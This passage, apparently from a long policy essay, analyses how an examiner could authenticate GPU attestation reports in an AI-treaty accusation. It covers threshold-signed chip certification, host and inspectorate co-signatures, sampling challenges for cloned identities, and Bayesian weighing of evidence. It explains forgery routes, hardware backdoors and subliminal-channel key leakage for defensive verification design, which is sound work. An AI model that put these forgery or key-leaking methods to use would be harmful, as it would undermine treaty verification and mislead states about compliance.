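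The procedure was also unpopular. At least six contractors worked on the specifications, and many staff struggled to understand public-key cryptography. Even users who understood the system and thought it worked disliked the extra work and computing. Crawford and Chadwick concluded that confidence in the data came mostly from the number of countries, people and types of sensor involved, all of which predated the signatures.

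The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses modern surveillance cameras that sign their pictures inside tamper-indicating housings. The agency manages the keys centrally, so an inspected state has to trust it not to misuse them. No comparable agency exists for AI chips, so the states would have to create one or divide its role among themselves.

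### Secrets the manufacturer never holds

If a chip generates its own secret, the manufacturer has no copy to misuse. Each chip needs a good source of random numbers, and the factory has to record the public key, but neither should add much to the price of an AI chip. The accused state has no part in this, so it gains no veto over true reports. But the manufacturer still issues the certificate and could certify chips that don't exist.

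Caliptra, an open-source design for the security core of server chips, lets the owner add a secret after delivery. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. The chip combines a factory secret *u* with the owner's secret *e* to derive a key:

*k* = *f*(*u*, *e*).

Someone who copied *u* at the factory can't calculate *k* without *e*, but they could choose a different owner secret, *e*′, and calculate *k*′ = *f*(*u*, *e*′). The chip's factory identity certifies the key that includes the owner's secret. Because that identity depends on *u* alone, the forger can also use it to certify *k*′, and an examiner would then see two keys with equally valid certificates.

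The owner can prevent this confusion by registering the genuine public key with a neutral body as soon as the chip arrives. A report signed with any other key would then fail verification, even if the manufacturer cooperated fully with the forger. The main cost is running the register.

When a state is accused, though, the chips' owner may be that state or a company it controls. The owner could refuse to register the chips, or replace the secret, if the design allows, and disown the earlier key. A treaty could require registration within 30 days of delivery and forbid changes without notice. That would work for declared data centres, but an operator who smuggled in 32,000 GPUs would not register them. For those chips, the examiner would have only the factory identity, with its weaknesses.

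### Adding the host's and an inspectorate's signatures

Simmons's design applies fairly directly to a data centre. The GPU signs its report with the key that the manufacturer certified. The host state's device signs the result, and an international inspectorate's sealed device signs it again. An accuser who had stolen every key at Nvidia would still lack two of the three signatures.

The extra signatures take little storage. In 90 days, 32,000 GPUs would send 2.88 million reports, and adding two 96-byte signatures to each would take about 550 megabytes. The equipment is a bigger expense, because the site's 4,000 servers need 8,000 extra devices, which somebody has to build, install, seal and inspect.

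A party could block evidence at several points in this system. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) described equipment that monitors nuclear warheads, signs its data and sends them to the host, which reviews them before forwarding them to the monitor. This protects the host's secrets, but it also lets the host withhold anything incriminating. The proposed test-ban seismometer partly avoided this problem. According to Omura, in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, it would have sent its data to both countries and perhaps to the United Nations. A data centre could use a similar arrangement in which the host's device has an hour to check a report for forbidden content, after which the report is sent with or without the host's signature.

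Numbering the reports makes it harder to hide a missing one. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia sensor that signs every message at the source and includes a counter that goes up by one each time. If message 811 follows message 809, the monitor knows that message 810 is missing. The sensor also destroys its secret key when it detects tampering, so a host could end the record by damaging the enclosure on purpose. The treaty should treat a gap or a broken enclosure as grounds for a prompt inspection, but not as proof of a violation, since equipment also fails by accident.

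Requiring three signatures helps much less when the accusation is about a secret site, because such a site has no inspectorate device to sign. If the examiner accepts only reports with all three signatures, a violator can escape by keeping its data centre undeclared. If the examiner accepts the GPU's signature alone, the accuser can still forge reports.

The sensible compromise is to let a report with three signatures support a finding against a state, and to let one with only the GPU's signature justify a request to inspect. Records from declared sites would still help in a case about a secret site, because they could show that a GPU named in the accusation was at a declared site at the time.

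### Splitting the key that certifies chips

Three signatures on each report don't stop a manufacturer from certifying invented chips. States could prevent this by dividing the certifying key among themselves with a threshold signature scheme. Its effectiveness depends on how many key holders must agree to sign.

Suppose that *n* states hold shares and any *m* of them can sign. The accuser and its allies hold *a* shares, and the accused state and its allies hold *b*. The accuser's group can't sign alone if *a* is less than *m*. The accused state's group can't block a signature if the remaining *n* − *b* holders are enough to sign. Both conditions hold when

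*a* < *m* ≤ *n* − *b*.

The table shows the result for five holders, two on the accuser's side, two on the accused state's side and one neutral.

| Holders who must agree | Can the accuser's side certify false chips alone? | Can the accused state's side block a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes, and so can any single holder |

With three signatures required, the outcome depends on the neutral state, which either side might bribe or threaten. Nine holders, in three groups of three, would be safer. Any threshold from four to six would then satisfy both conditions, and a threshold of five would require at least two neutral holders to side with the accuser.

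Dividing only the root key would achieve little, because a forger with one of the manufacturer's intermediate keys doesn't need the root. The states would also have to jointly approve the individual chips. They could do this in batches, by signing one root hash that covers the public keys of all the GPUs made in a day. A factory that made a million GPUs over 250 working days would need one joint signature for every 4,000 chips. The states would also need observers at the factory to confirm that those 4,000 chips exist, or they would be signing whatever list the manufacturer sent them.

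The mathematics is less of an obstacle than it was for Crawford and Chadwick. In 2024 the Internet Research Task Force published a specification for a threshold scheme called FROST. The states would still have to create the key together, so that nobody ever saw all of it, and keep backup shares somewhere safe. Simmons describes how American forces carried authentication codes in sealed packets that showed if anyone had opened them. An unopened packet was good evidence that its holder hadn't used the code inside. States could store their backup shares in the same way and let inspectors check the seals.

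A veto over certificates would apply to new chips and would not affect earlier reports. But a group of rivals could still hold up a country's chip production by refusing to sign. A manufacturer is unlikely to accept that risk unless a treaty or its own government requires it.

Firmware needs the same protection, since whoever can approve new firmware may be able to make a chip sign false statements. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could control the rules in their proposed guarantee processors. They also suggest that each processor could require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrives. Together, these would let any group large enough to prevent a quorum shut down every data centre that uses the chips, including its rival's. The states could avoid this by letting chips continue under the old rules when the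 key holders can't agree, but known security flaws would then go unfixed for longer.

### Joint landmarks, joint logs and the operator's word

A threshold also solves much of the problem of false landmarks. The examiner can use three landmarks, run by the accuser, the accused state and a neutral party, and accept any two that agree. With only the accuser's landmark, the accuser could invent a 1-millisecond reply. If the examiner also required a matching time from the accused state's landmark, that state could block a true location by reporting a slow reply. Three landmarks in each place would cost about three times as much as one, or up to $37.5 million a year worldwide, based on the estimate that Avellar and Grunewald cite.

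Logs can follow the same rule. Suppose the accuser, the accused state and a neutral body each run an append-only log, and a report counts as dated once two logs have recorded its digest. The accuser would need help to give a report a false date, and the accused state couldn't block a true report by refusing to record it. The logs would contain only digests, so the accused state would learn nothing from them about its accuser's sources.

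The cheapest measure is to have the operator of a data centre vouch for its machines. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement does this, and Proof of Cloud does it with outside witnesses. A forger who extracted a key from a server in its own laboratory would fail this test, because the operator it wanted to frame would not have endorsed that server.

This measure gives the accused state a complete veto, because the operator of a secret site will not endorse it. Endorsements are therefore mainly useful to the defence. A cloud company might still lie to help a friendly government, so an endorsement is stronger evidence if independent witnesses have confirmed it.

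### When the chip has a hidden backdoor

Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, separates two things a monitor has to establish: that the equipment reports accurately, and that the data comes from that equipment unaltered. Sharing keys helps almost only with the second. If the manufacturer built a backdoor into the GPU, the states could jointly certify the chip's key in good faith and still receive false reports.

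A backdoor might leak the chip's secret key. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that a valid signature can carry a hidden message. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same text has many valid signatures, and the signer can convey information by choosing among them. Anyone with the public key sees an ordinary signature. A GPU that hid one bit in each daily report would leak a 256-bit key in about eight and a half months. A better design could leak it much faster, because the hidden message can be as long as the open one in the ElGamal scheme that Simmons analysed.

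The host's and inspectorate's signatures limit the damage from a leaked GPU key, because an accuser who uses the key to sign false reports elsewhere can't add the other two signatures. They don't help if a backdoor makes the GPU itself sign a false report inside the data centre. The host's and inspectorate's devices would receive that report from the right chip at the right time, and would sign it.

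Both of the main proposals for AI verification address untrusted suppliers. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be open for anyone to audit and its supply chain to be monitored to the satisfaction of every state involved. Baker and colleagues also call for open, heavily vetted designs for the security parts of the chip. They also suggest scanning finished chips to check that the physical layout matches the published design. They list this as an unsolved research problem and expect that states could get around chip-based checks until there is substantial progress.

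Random sampling would make the scans affordable. Suppose that 500 of 32,000 chips, or about 1.6%, contain a backdoor. If inspectors pick 300 at random and take them apart, their chance of finding at least one with the backdoor is 1 − (1 − 500/32,000)³⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the manufacturer put the backdoor in every chip, the first scan would reveal it.

That calculation assumes that the scan can detect the backdoor. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes research in which a change to the chemical treatment of the silicon altered a circuit without adding components or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Simmons's "complete technical solution" covered only the data. For the electronics, Cankaya quotes a review which found, after three decades of attempts to build equipment that both sides in a nuclear treaty could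 trust, "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Simmons let each party bring its own signing device, which reduces the need to trust anyone else's. But the host then has to accept foreign electronics next to its most valuable AI models. According to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory on equipment for arms-control inspections, the monitoring side cannot supply "black boxes", and either party can veto the design of the whole system. The inspectorate could meet both concerns by delivering twice as many devices as it needs. The host would pick half at random to take apart, and the inspectorate would install the rest.

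No arrangement of keys can correct a false measurement, so the best protection against a backdoored GPU is a measurement taken by a separate device. Baker and colleagues propose network taps and power sensors, and want both sides to vet these devices and guard the small computing clusters that analyse the data. If a GPU's telemetry shows six weeks of heavy training but an independent meter shows the rack almost idle, the examiner has a strong reason to doubt the telemetry. To make the two records agree, the accuser would also have to corrupt equipment from a second supplier.

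### What could protect chips already sold

In the next few years, an accuser is most likely to name GPUs that already exist, and nobody can change the secrets in their fuses.

| Measure | For chips already sold | With new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Secret generated inside the chip | Not possible | The manufacturer has no copy |
| Owner's added secret | Only if the chip was designed for one | Every owner can add one on delivery |
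| Host's and inspectorate's signatures | Possible with external devices | The devices can sit in the chip's own sealed enclosure |
| Joint certification | A joint register of existing chips | Joint approval of each batch at the factory |
| Joint landmarks and logs | Possible | The chip can answer a landmark faster and more predictably |
| Operator's endorsement | Possible | Little improvement |
| Protection against backdoors | Independent meters and network taps | Open designs that several states can inspect |

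External devices have a weakness on existing servers, because the GPU's report passes through other components before it reaches them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that is designed for existing AI hardware and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. It relies on guards, access controls and inspections to ensure the devices are correctly wired, so signing keys aren't its only defence against tampering. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine the silicon, but they would need the host's permission to enter the building, so this system too is limited to declared sites.

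A joint register is probably the most useful step states could take now. Several states could obtain Nvidia's full list of public device keys for the H100, compare it with production and sales records, and sign it together before any dispute arises. If an accuser later presented a GPU supposedly made before the signing but missing from the list, the examiner could reject its reports without having to establish who had misused Nvidia's keys. The register wouldn't help detect a copied key, since the chip it came from would be on the list. Every participating government would also learn how many advanced chips its rivals had bought, which some would find unacceptable.

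## Working through an accusation from receipt to finding

The case in this section is invented, as are all numbers not attributed to a named source. A treaty bans undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. On 1 September the accuser gives the examiner a drive containing 60,000 attestation reports, one for each day of June from each of 2,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. A second folder holds power readings that show a heavy, steady load. The accuser says an informant copied everything from a server at an undeclared site in the accused state.

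The alleged run would break the treaty. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it performs about 10²¹ operations in 30 days, and 2,000 chips perform about 2.1 × 10²⁴. The run would need at least 965 of the chips to exceed the limit.

Nuclear inspectors already act on tips of this kind. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how national intelligence agencies volunteer information to international inspectors, who combine it with their own, identify a suspect site and investigate it. An earlier inspection system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones. The examiner therefore shouldn't dismiss the file just because it comes from a government with a stake in the outcome.

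### Preserving the file

Digital data can be easy to change, but investigators have powerful ways to detect changes, according to *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), a US government guide for people who look after evidence. The examiner computes a hash of the whole drive in front of representatives of both governments, seals the original and works only on copies. Anyone who takes the original out of storage signs for it. If the drive is solid-state, the examiner also puts a copy on a more durable medium because, according to the guide, such drives can't be relied on to keep their data for even a year without power.

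These precautions show that nobody has changed the file since 1 September. For what happened before then, the examiner relies on the accuser's account. The *Berkeley Protocol*, the UN human rights office's guide to investigations that use online sources, warns that material can't reliably establish facts if investigators used unsound methods to collect or preserve it. So the examiner asks who copied the reports, from which machine, on what date, and whether anyone converted the files or left some out.

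The accuser replies that it received the drive on 5 July and has changed nothing, but it understandably won't identify the informant, who could go to prison. As a result, nobody outside the accuser's government can confirm where the file was before July.

The examiner continues because the drive contains the original signed reports. If it had held only a spreadsheet or the verification service's verdicts, the examiner would have demanded the originals next. The same day, the examiner asks Nvidia, the server makers and the large cloud companies to preserve their records for June.

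### Checking signatures, serial numbers and dates

All 60,000 signatures are valid, and the firmware measurements match Nvidia's approved values. If some signatures had failed, the pattern of failures could have helped explain why. For example, 240 failures from a single eight-GPU server would suggest that the informant's copy was damaged, while failures scattered across many chips, all in reports with the same date, would suggest that someone had edited those reports.

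The examiner also notes that the power readings are unsigned and that the drive contains no reports from the servers' main processors that would identify the software. The claim that the chips trained a model therefore rests on the accuser's word and the unsigned readings. The examiner sets the readings aside and continues with the chips' identities.

Someone may have forged the serial numbers on chips and racks, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend using them as a first screen and then confirming the result by having a powered-on chip attest. Nvidia confirms that it made all 2,000 GPUs and sold them to one server maker, which built them into 250 servers and shipped them to three resellers in a third country, where the records end.

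Trails often stop at a reseller. Nvidia has only a few major distributors, but many small firms resell the chips worldwide, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to track every chip through these firms. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Without such a system, the broken trail is not evidence against either government. The accuser's list of AI chips it has seized or bought through intermediaries includes none of the 2,000, but the list may be incomplete.

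The examiner next checks the dates. Nvidia's status service returns "good" for 1,998 of the device certificates and "revoked" for two, both of them revoked since 10 August. A timestamping service in a neutral country confirms that it received digests of all 60,000 reports on 6 July, so the reports existed by then. A thief could still have backdated them to June, because someone could have copied the chips' keys while they were in transit months earlier. The examiner marks the two revoked chips but keeps them in the pool because the later tests check for copied keys.

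The examiner searches for duplicate identities and finds none. Nvidia and the cloud companies have no record of any of the chips contacting them in June. Both a secret site and an accuser with 250 servers in a warehouse would keep their chips off the internet, so the missing records don't show which of them had the chips. The examiner can't learn much more from documents and decides to look for the physical chips.

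### Challenging a random sample

Finding all 2,000 chips would take too long, so the examiner tests a sample. Suppose that a share *f* of the identities are clones, and that a challenge would expose each of them, for example because the genuine chip answers from another country. If the examiner tests *n* identities at random, the chance of finding at least one clone is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With 5% clones and 60 tests, this gives 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

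The formula treats each test as a draw from the full set, but the examiner won't test the same chip twice. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, gives the exact version that Los Alamos National Laboratory uses to check its stocks of nuclear material. The probability of finding no defective item is

*p* = (*N* − *d*)! (*N* − *n*)! / [*N*! (*N* − *d* − *n*)!],

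where *N* is the number of items, *d* the number of defective ones, *n* the size of the sample, and the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that number. For 2,000 identities, 100 clones and 60 tests, *p* is about 4.4%, so the chance of finding a clone is 95.6%. Wendelberger's tables show that 58 tests would already reach 95%.

The size of the file makes little difference. With the same 5% share of clones, a file of 100 chips would need 45 tests and one of ten million 59. The share of clones matters much more, as the simple formula shows for a sample of 60.

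| Clones among the 2,000 identities | Chance that 60 tests find at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 (1%) | 45% |
| 40 (2%) | 70% |
| 100 (5%) | 95% |
| 200 (10%) | 99.8% |

The examiner has to decide what share of false identities is worth detecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases this choice on how much material would be dangerous. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes the agency's measure as the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material. In the chip case, the alleged run would fall below the treaty limit only if at least 1,036 of the 2,000 identities were false. Five tests would find at least one false identity in such a file about 97% of the time. The examiner uses 60 tests because even 100 clones would show that somebody had forged part of the file, which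 would cast doubt on the rest.

All these figures assume that a test never misses a clone. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, considers a search for nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites, using a method that detects a warhead in 90% of inspections of satellites that carry one. If inspectors check a random tenth of the satellites and five carry warheads, each warhead has a 9% chance of discovery, and the chance of finding at least one is only about 37%. Similarly, if a challenge exposed only half of the clones it reached, 60 tests would find at least one in a file with 5% clones about 78% of the time. The examiner would need about 120 tests to get back to 95%.

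Neither government should be able to predict or influence the sample. After recording the hash of the drive, the examiner announces that a public random number due the next day will determine which 60 identities to test. An accuser who knew the choice in advance could make sure that those 60 would pass.

The examiner then asks the resellers, their known customers and the accused state to produce the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a nearby embassy or consulate, because a deadline this short helps to show that the chip was already in the country. A neutral laboratory would suit this case better than the accuser's embassy. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that owners may also prefer to send chips to a neutral site rather than let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

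At the laboratory, the examiner follows roughly the order Shavit proposes for chip inspections. The examiner first checks the serial number to see whether this is the right chip. Shavit would then read the chip's log of its past work. These GPUs keep no such log, so the examiner instead sends the chip a fresh nonce and compares its answer with the identity in the file. Finally, the examiner looks for signs of tampering, which Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave.

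An answer over a network wouldn't be enough, because someone with a copied key could send it too. Tee and Happel propose hardware fingerprints and have tested them on 24 GPUs, but fingerprints can't help with these 2,000 chips because the manufacturer would have had to record them before selling the chips.

Companies in the accused state send in 14 of the 60 chips, and the other 46 don't appear. The 14 chips respond correctly and show no signs of tampering. The companies' invoices show that they bought these chips second-hand from a foreign broker in late July.

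The 14 chips fit the accuser's story, because an operator who had finished a prohibited run in June might well sell the hardware. They also fit a fabrication in which the accuser ran the servers in its own warehouse in June, saved their reports, and sold some of the servers into the accused state in July. The examiner tries to trace the broker, but the firm has closed.

### When chips do not answer

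Shavit compares chip inspections to financial audits, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. That inference is reasonable when a company has declared its chips and agreed to inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks on chip use in the same setting, where the owner is known, legitimate and working with the inspectors. In this case nobody admits to owning the 46 missing chips, and a guilty party is as likely to deny it as an innocent one.

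Ordinary breakdowns explain very little of the silence. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year among 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, or about nine in every 2,000. The underlying study, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), used two and a half years of error records from the centre's Delta system. At that rate, about two of the 2,000 chips would have failed between June and September, and probably none of the 60 in the sample. Even if chips at a secret site failed ten times as fast, the examiner would expect fewer than one failure in the sample.

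The remaining explanations are that somebody has hidden the chips, resold them or put them in storage, or that the examiner's request never reached whoever has them. None of these points clearly to one government. If the silence is about as likely when the accusation is true as when it is false, it shouldn't change the examiner's view.

Silence becomes informative when the examiner can link it to someone. A refusal to produce 20 of the missing chips would count against the accused state if customs records showed that a company there had imported them, or against the accuser if a shipping firm had delivered them to a warehouse rented by the accuser's defence ministry. Avellar and Grunewald treat an unreturned chip as a reason for further inquiry or an audit of the site, and the examiner should do the same.

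The missing chips also weaken the search for clones. Only 14 identities received a real test. If 5% of the identities in the file were clones, 14 tests would find at least one about 51% of the time, instead of the 95% expected from 60 tests. Even 51% is optimistic, because a careful forger would copy chips that were unlikely to answer. At the same response rate, the examiner would have to challenge about 257 chips to get 60 answers, and would still learn little about chips that never respond.

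The final check is a visit to the alleged site, since physical access can often substitute for technical methods, as Scher and Thiergart point out. While the governments negotiate over access, the examiner has to judge how strongly the existing evidence supports the accusation.

### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. Let *V* be the claim that the accused state carried out the prohibited run, and *E* the evidence that the accuser has presented reports that pass the checks so far. The rule is

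*P*(*V* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *V*) × *P*(*V*) / [*P*(*E* | *V*) × *P*(*V*) + *P*(*E* | not *V*) × *P*(not *V*)].

*P*(*V*), the prior, is the probability of a violation before the examiner sees the reports. *P*(not *V*), the probability of no violation, is 1 − *P*(*V*). *P*(*E* | *V*) is the chance that such reports would turn up if the violation were real. It is well below 100%, because most secret sites don't have an informant who can copy thousands of files. *P*(*E* | not *V*) is the chance that such reports would turn up without a violation, through fabrication or an honest mistake. The result, *P*(*V* | *E*), is the probability of a violation after the examiner takes the reports into account.

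Suppose that the prior is 10%, the chance of such reports with a violation is 50% and the chance without one is 5%. Then

*P*(*V* | *E*) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 53%.

Out of 1,000 situations like this one, 100 would involve a violation, and 50 of those would produce such a file. The other 900 would produce 45 false files. Of the 95 files, 50 would therefore contain a true accusation. Valid signatures on 60,000 reports have raised the probability of a violation from 10% to 53%, which is a large increase but leaves the accusation only slightly more likely to be true than false.

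The 5% could come from two separate estimates. Perhaps a hostile government would try to fabricate a case in 10% of the situations without a violation, and half of its attempts would pass the checks. Shared custody leaves the government's motive alone but makes success much harder. If each report also needed signatures from the host state and an international inspectorate, perhaps only one attempt in a hundred would pass. The chance of such reports without a violation would then fall to 0.1%, and the result would be

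0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001 × 0.9) ≈ 98%.

The 98% applies only to reports from a declared site, so the accuser in this case can't claim it.

All of these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has a record of past chip accusations from which to calculate them. Arms-control researchers have the same difficulty. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) examines a model of a weapons inspection built around the question "Is the Host cheating?", for which there was little or no earlier data. The paper replaces the model's exact probabilities with looser constraints and shows that the results can still help with a decision. An examiner can likewise try a range of values and see whether the conclusion changes.

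*vVote* (2014), a paper on an electronic voting system, examines how likely fraud remains after a sample of ballots reveals none. Since nobody knows the prior chance of fraud, the paper shows how the answer changes with different priors. The table does the same for the chip case, keeping the chance of such reports if there was a violation at 50%.

| Prior chance of a violation | Result if false reports have a 5% chance | Result if false reports have a 0.1% chance |
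|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 83% |
| 10% | 53% | 98% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.8% |

The two governments will disagree about the prior probability of a violation. If the chance of a false report were 5%, an accused state that insists on a prior of 1% and an accuser that insists on 50% would reach opposite conclusions from the same file. If that chance were 0.1%, both would have to accept that a violation was likely.

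The chance of false reports therefore matters most. Halving it has the same effect as doubling the chance of such reports when there is a violation, but that second chance can't exceed 100%, and even at 100% the result would be only 69%. The chance of false reports can fall by a factor of 50 or more. The examiner's checks and the design of a treaty can also improve this input more than any other, whereas the prior depends on politics and intelligence that few outsiders can test.

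The examiner should count the file as one piece of evidence and add to it only what comes from a separate source. A forger who can produce one false report by misusing a manufacturer's key, or by running chips in a warehouse, can produce 60,000 in the same way. Applying the rule separately to each report would therefore overstate the evidence. With the original inputs, the reports are ten times as likely with a violation as without one. Treating just three reports as independent would raise that factor to 1,000 and the probability of a violation from 10% to over 99%.

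### Choosing a finding

The examiner's finding covers only the reports. Whether the state committed a violation is a separate decision, because chips at the alleged site might have been doing permitted work. In the table, "genuine" means the named chips signed the reports at the alleged site on the alleged dates. "Forged" covers invented signatures and real signatures that somebody deliberately attributed to the wrong date or place.

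The evidence so far leaves the hypothetical case unresolved. The signatures, production records and timestamps are in order, and the 14 chips are real, but no evidence from outside the accuser's control shows that any of the 2,000 chips were at the site in June. The examiner should report this and list the missing evidence, including the broker's records, the informant's account and access to the site.

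| Finding | Minimum evidence | Errors that lead to a wrong finding |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Original reports with valid signatures; identities that match production records; independent proof of the dates; no clones in about 60 answered challenges; evidence from outside the accuser's control that the chips were at the site | Counting thousands of signatures as independent evidence; trusting unsigned power readings because they came with signed reports; treating silence as a confession; assuming that chips found in the country in September were there in June |
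| Forged | A contradiction that innocent mistakes can't explain, such as a chip that reliable records place elsewhere on the date of its report, or a certificate for a chip that no factory made; for the whole file, similar contradictions across a random sample or proof of a common source | Rejecting 2,000 identities because of one clerical error; mistaking a repair or firmware update for a clone; discarding every report whose certificate was revoked later; accepting a claim of key theft without details |
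| Unresolved | A record of every check that the examiner could carry out, showing that the evidence still fits both a violation and a fabrication; a list of what is missing and who could supply it | Stopping before asking for the original files or a site visit; letting either government block a finding by withholding records; presenting 53% as a measurement when its inputs are guesses |
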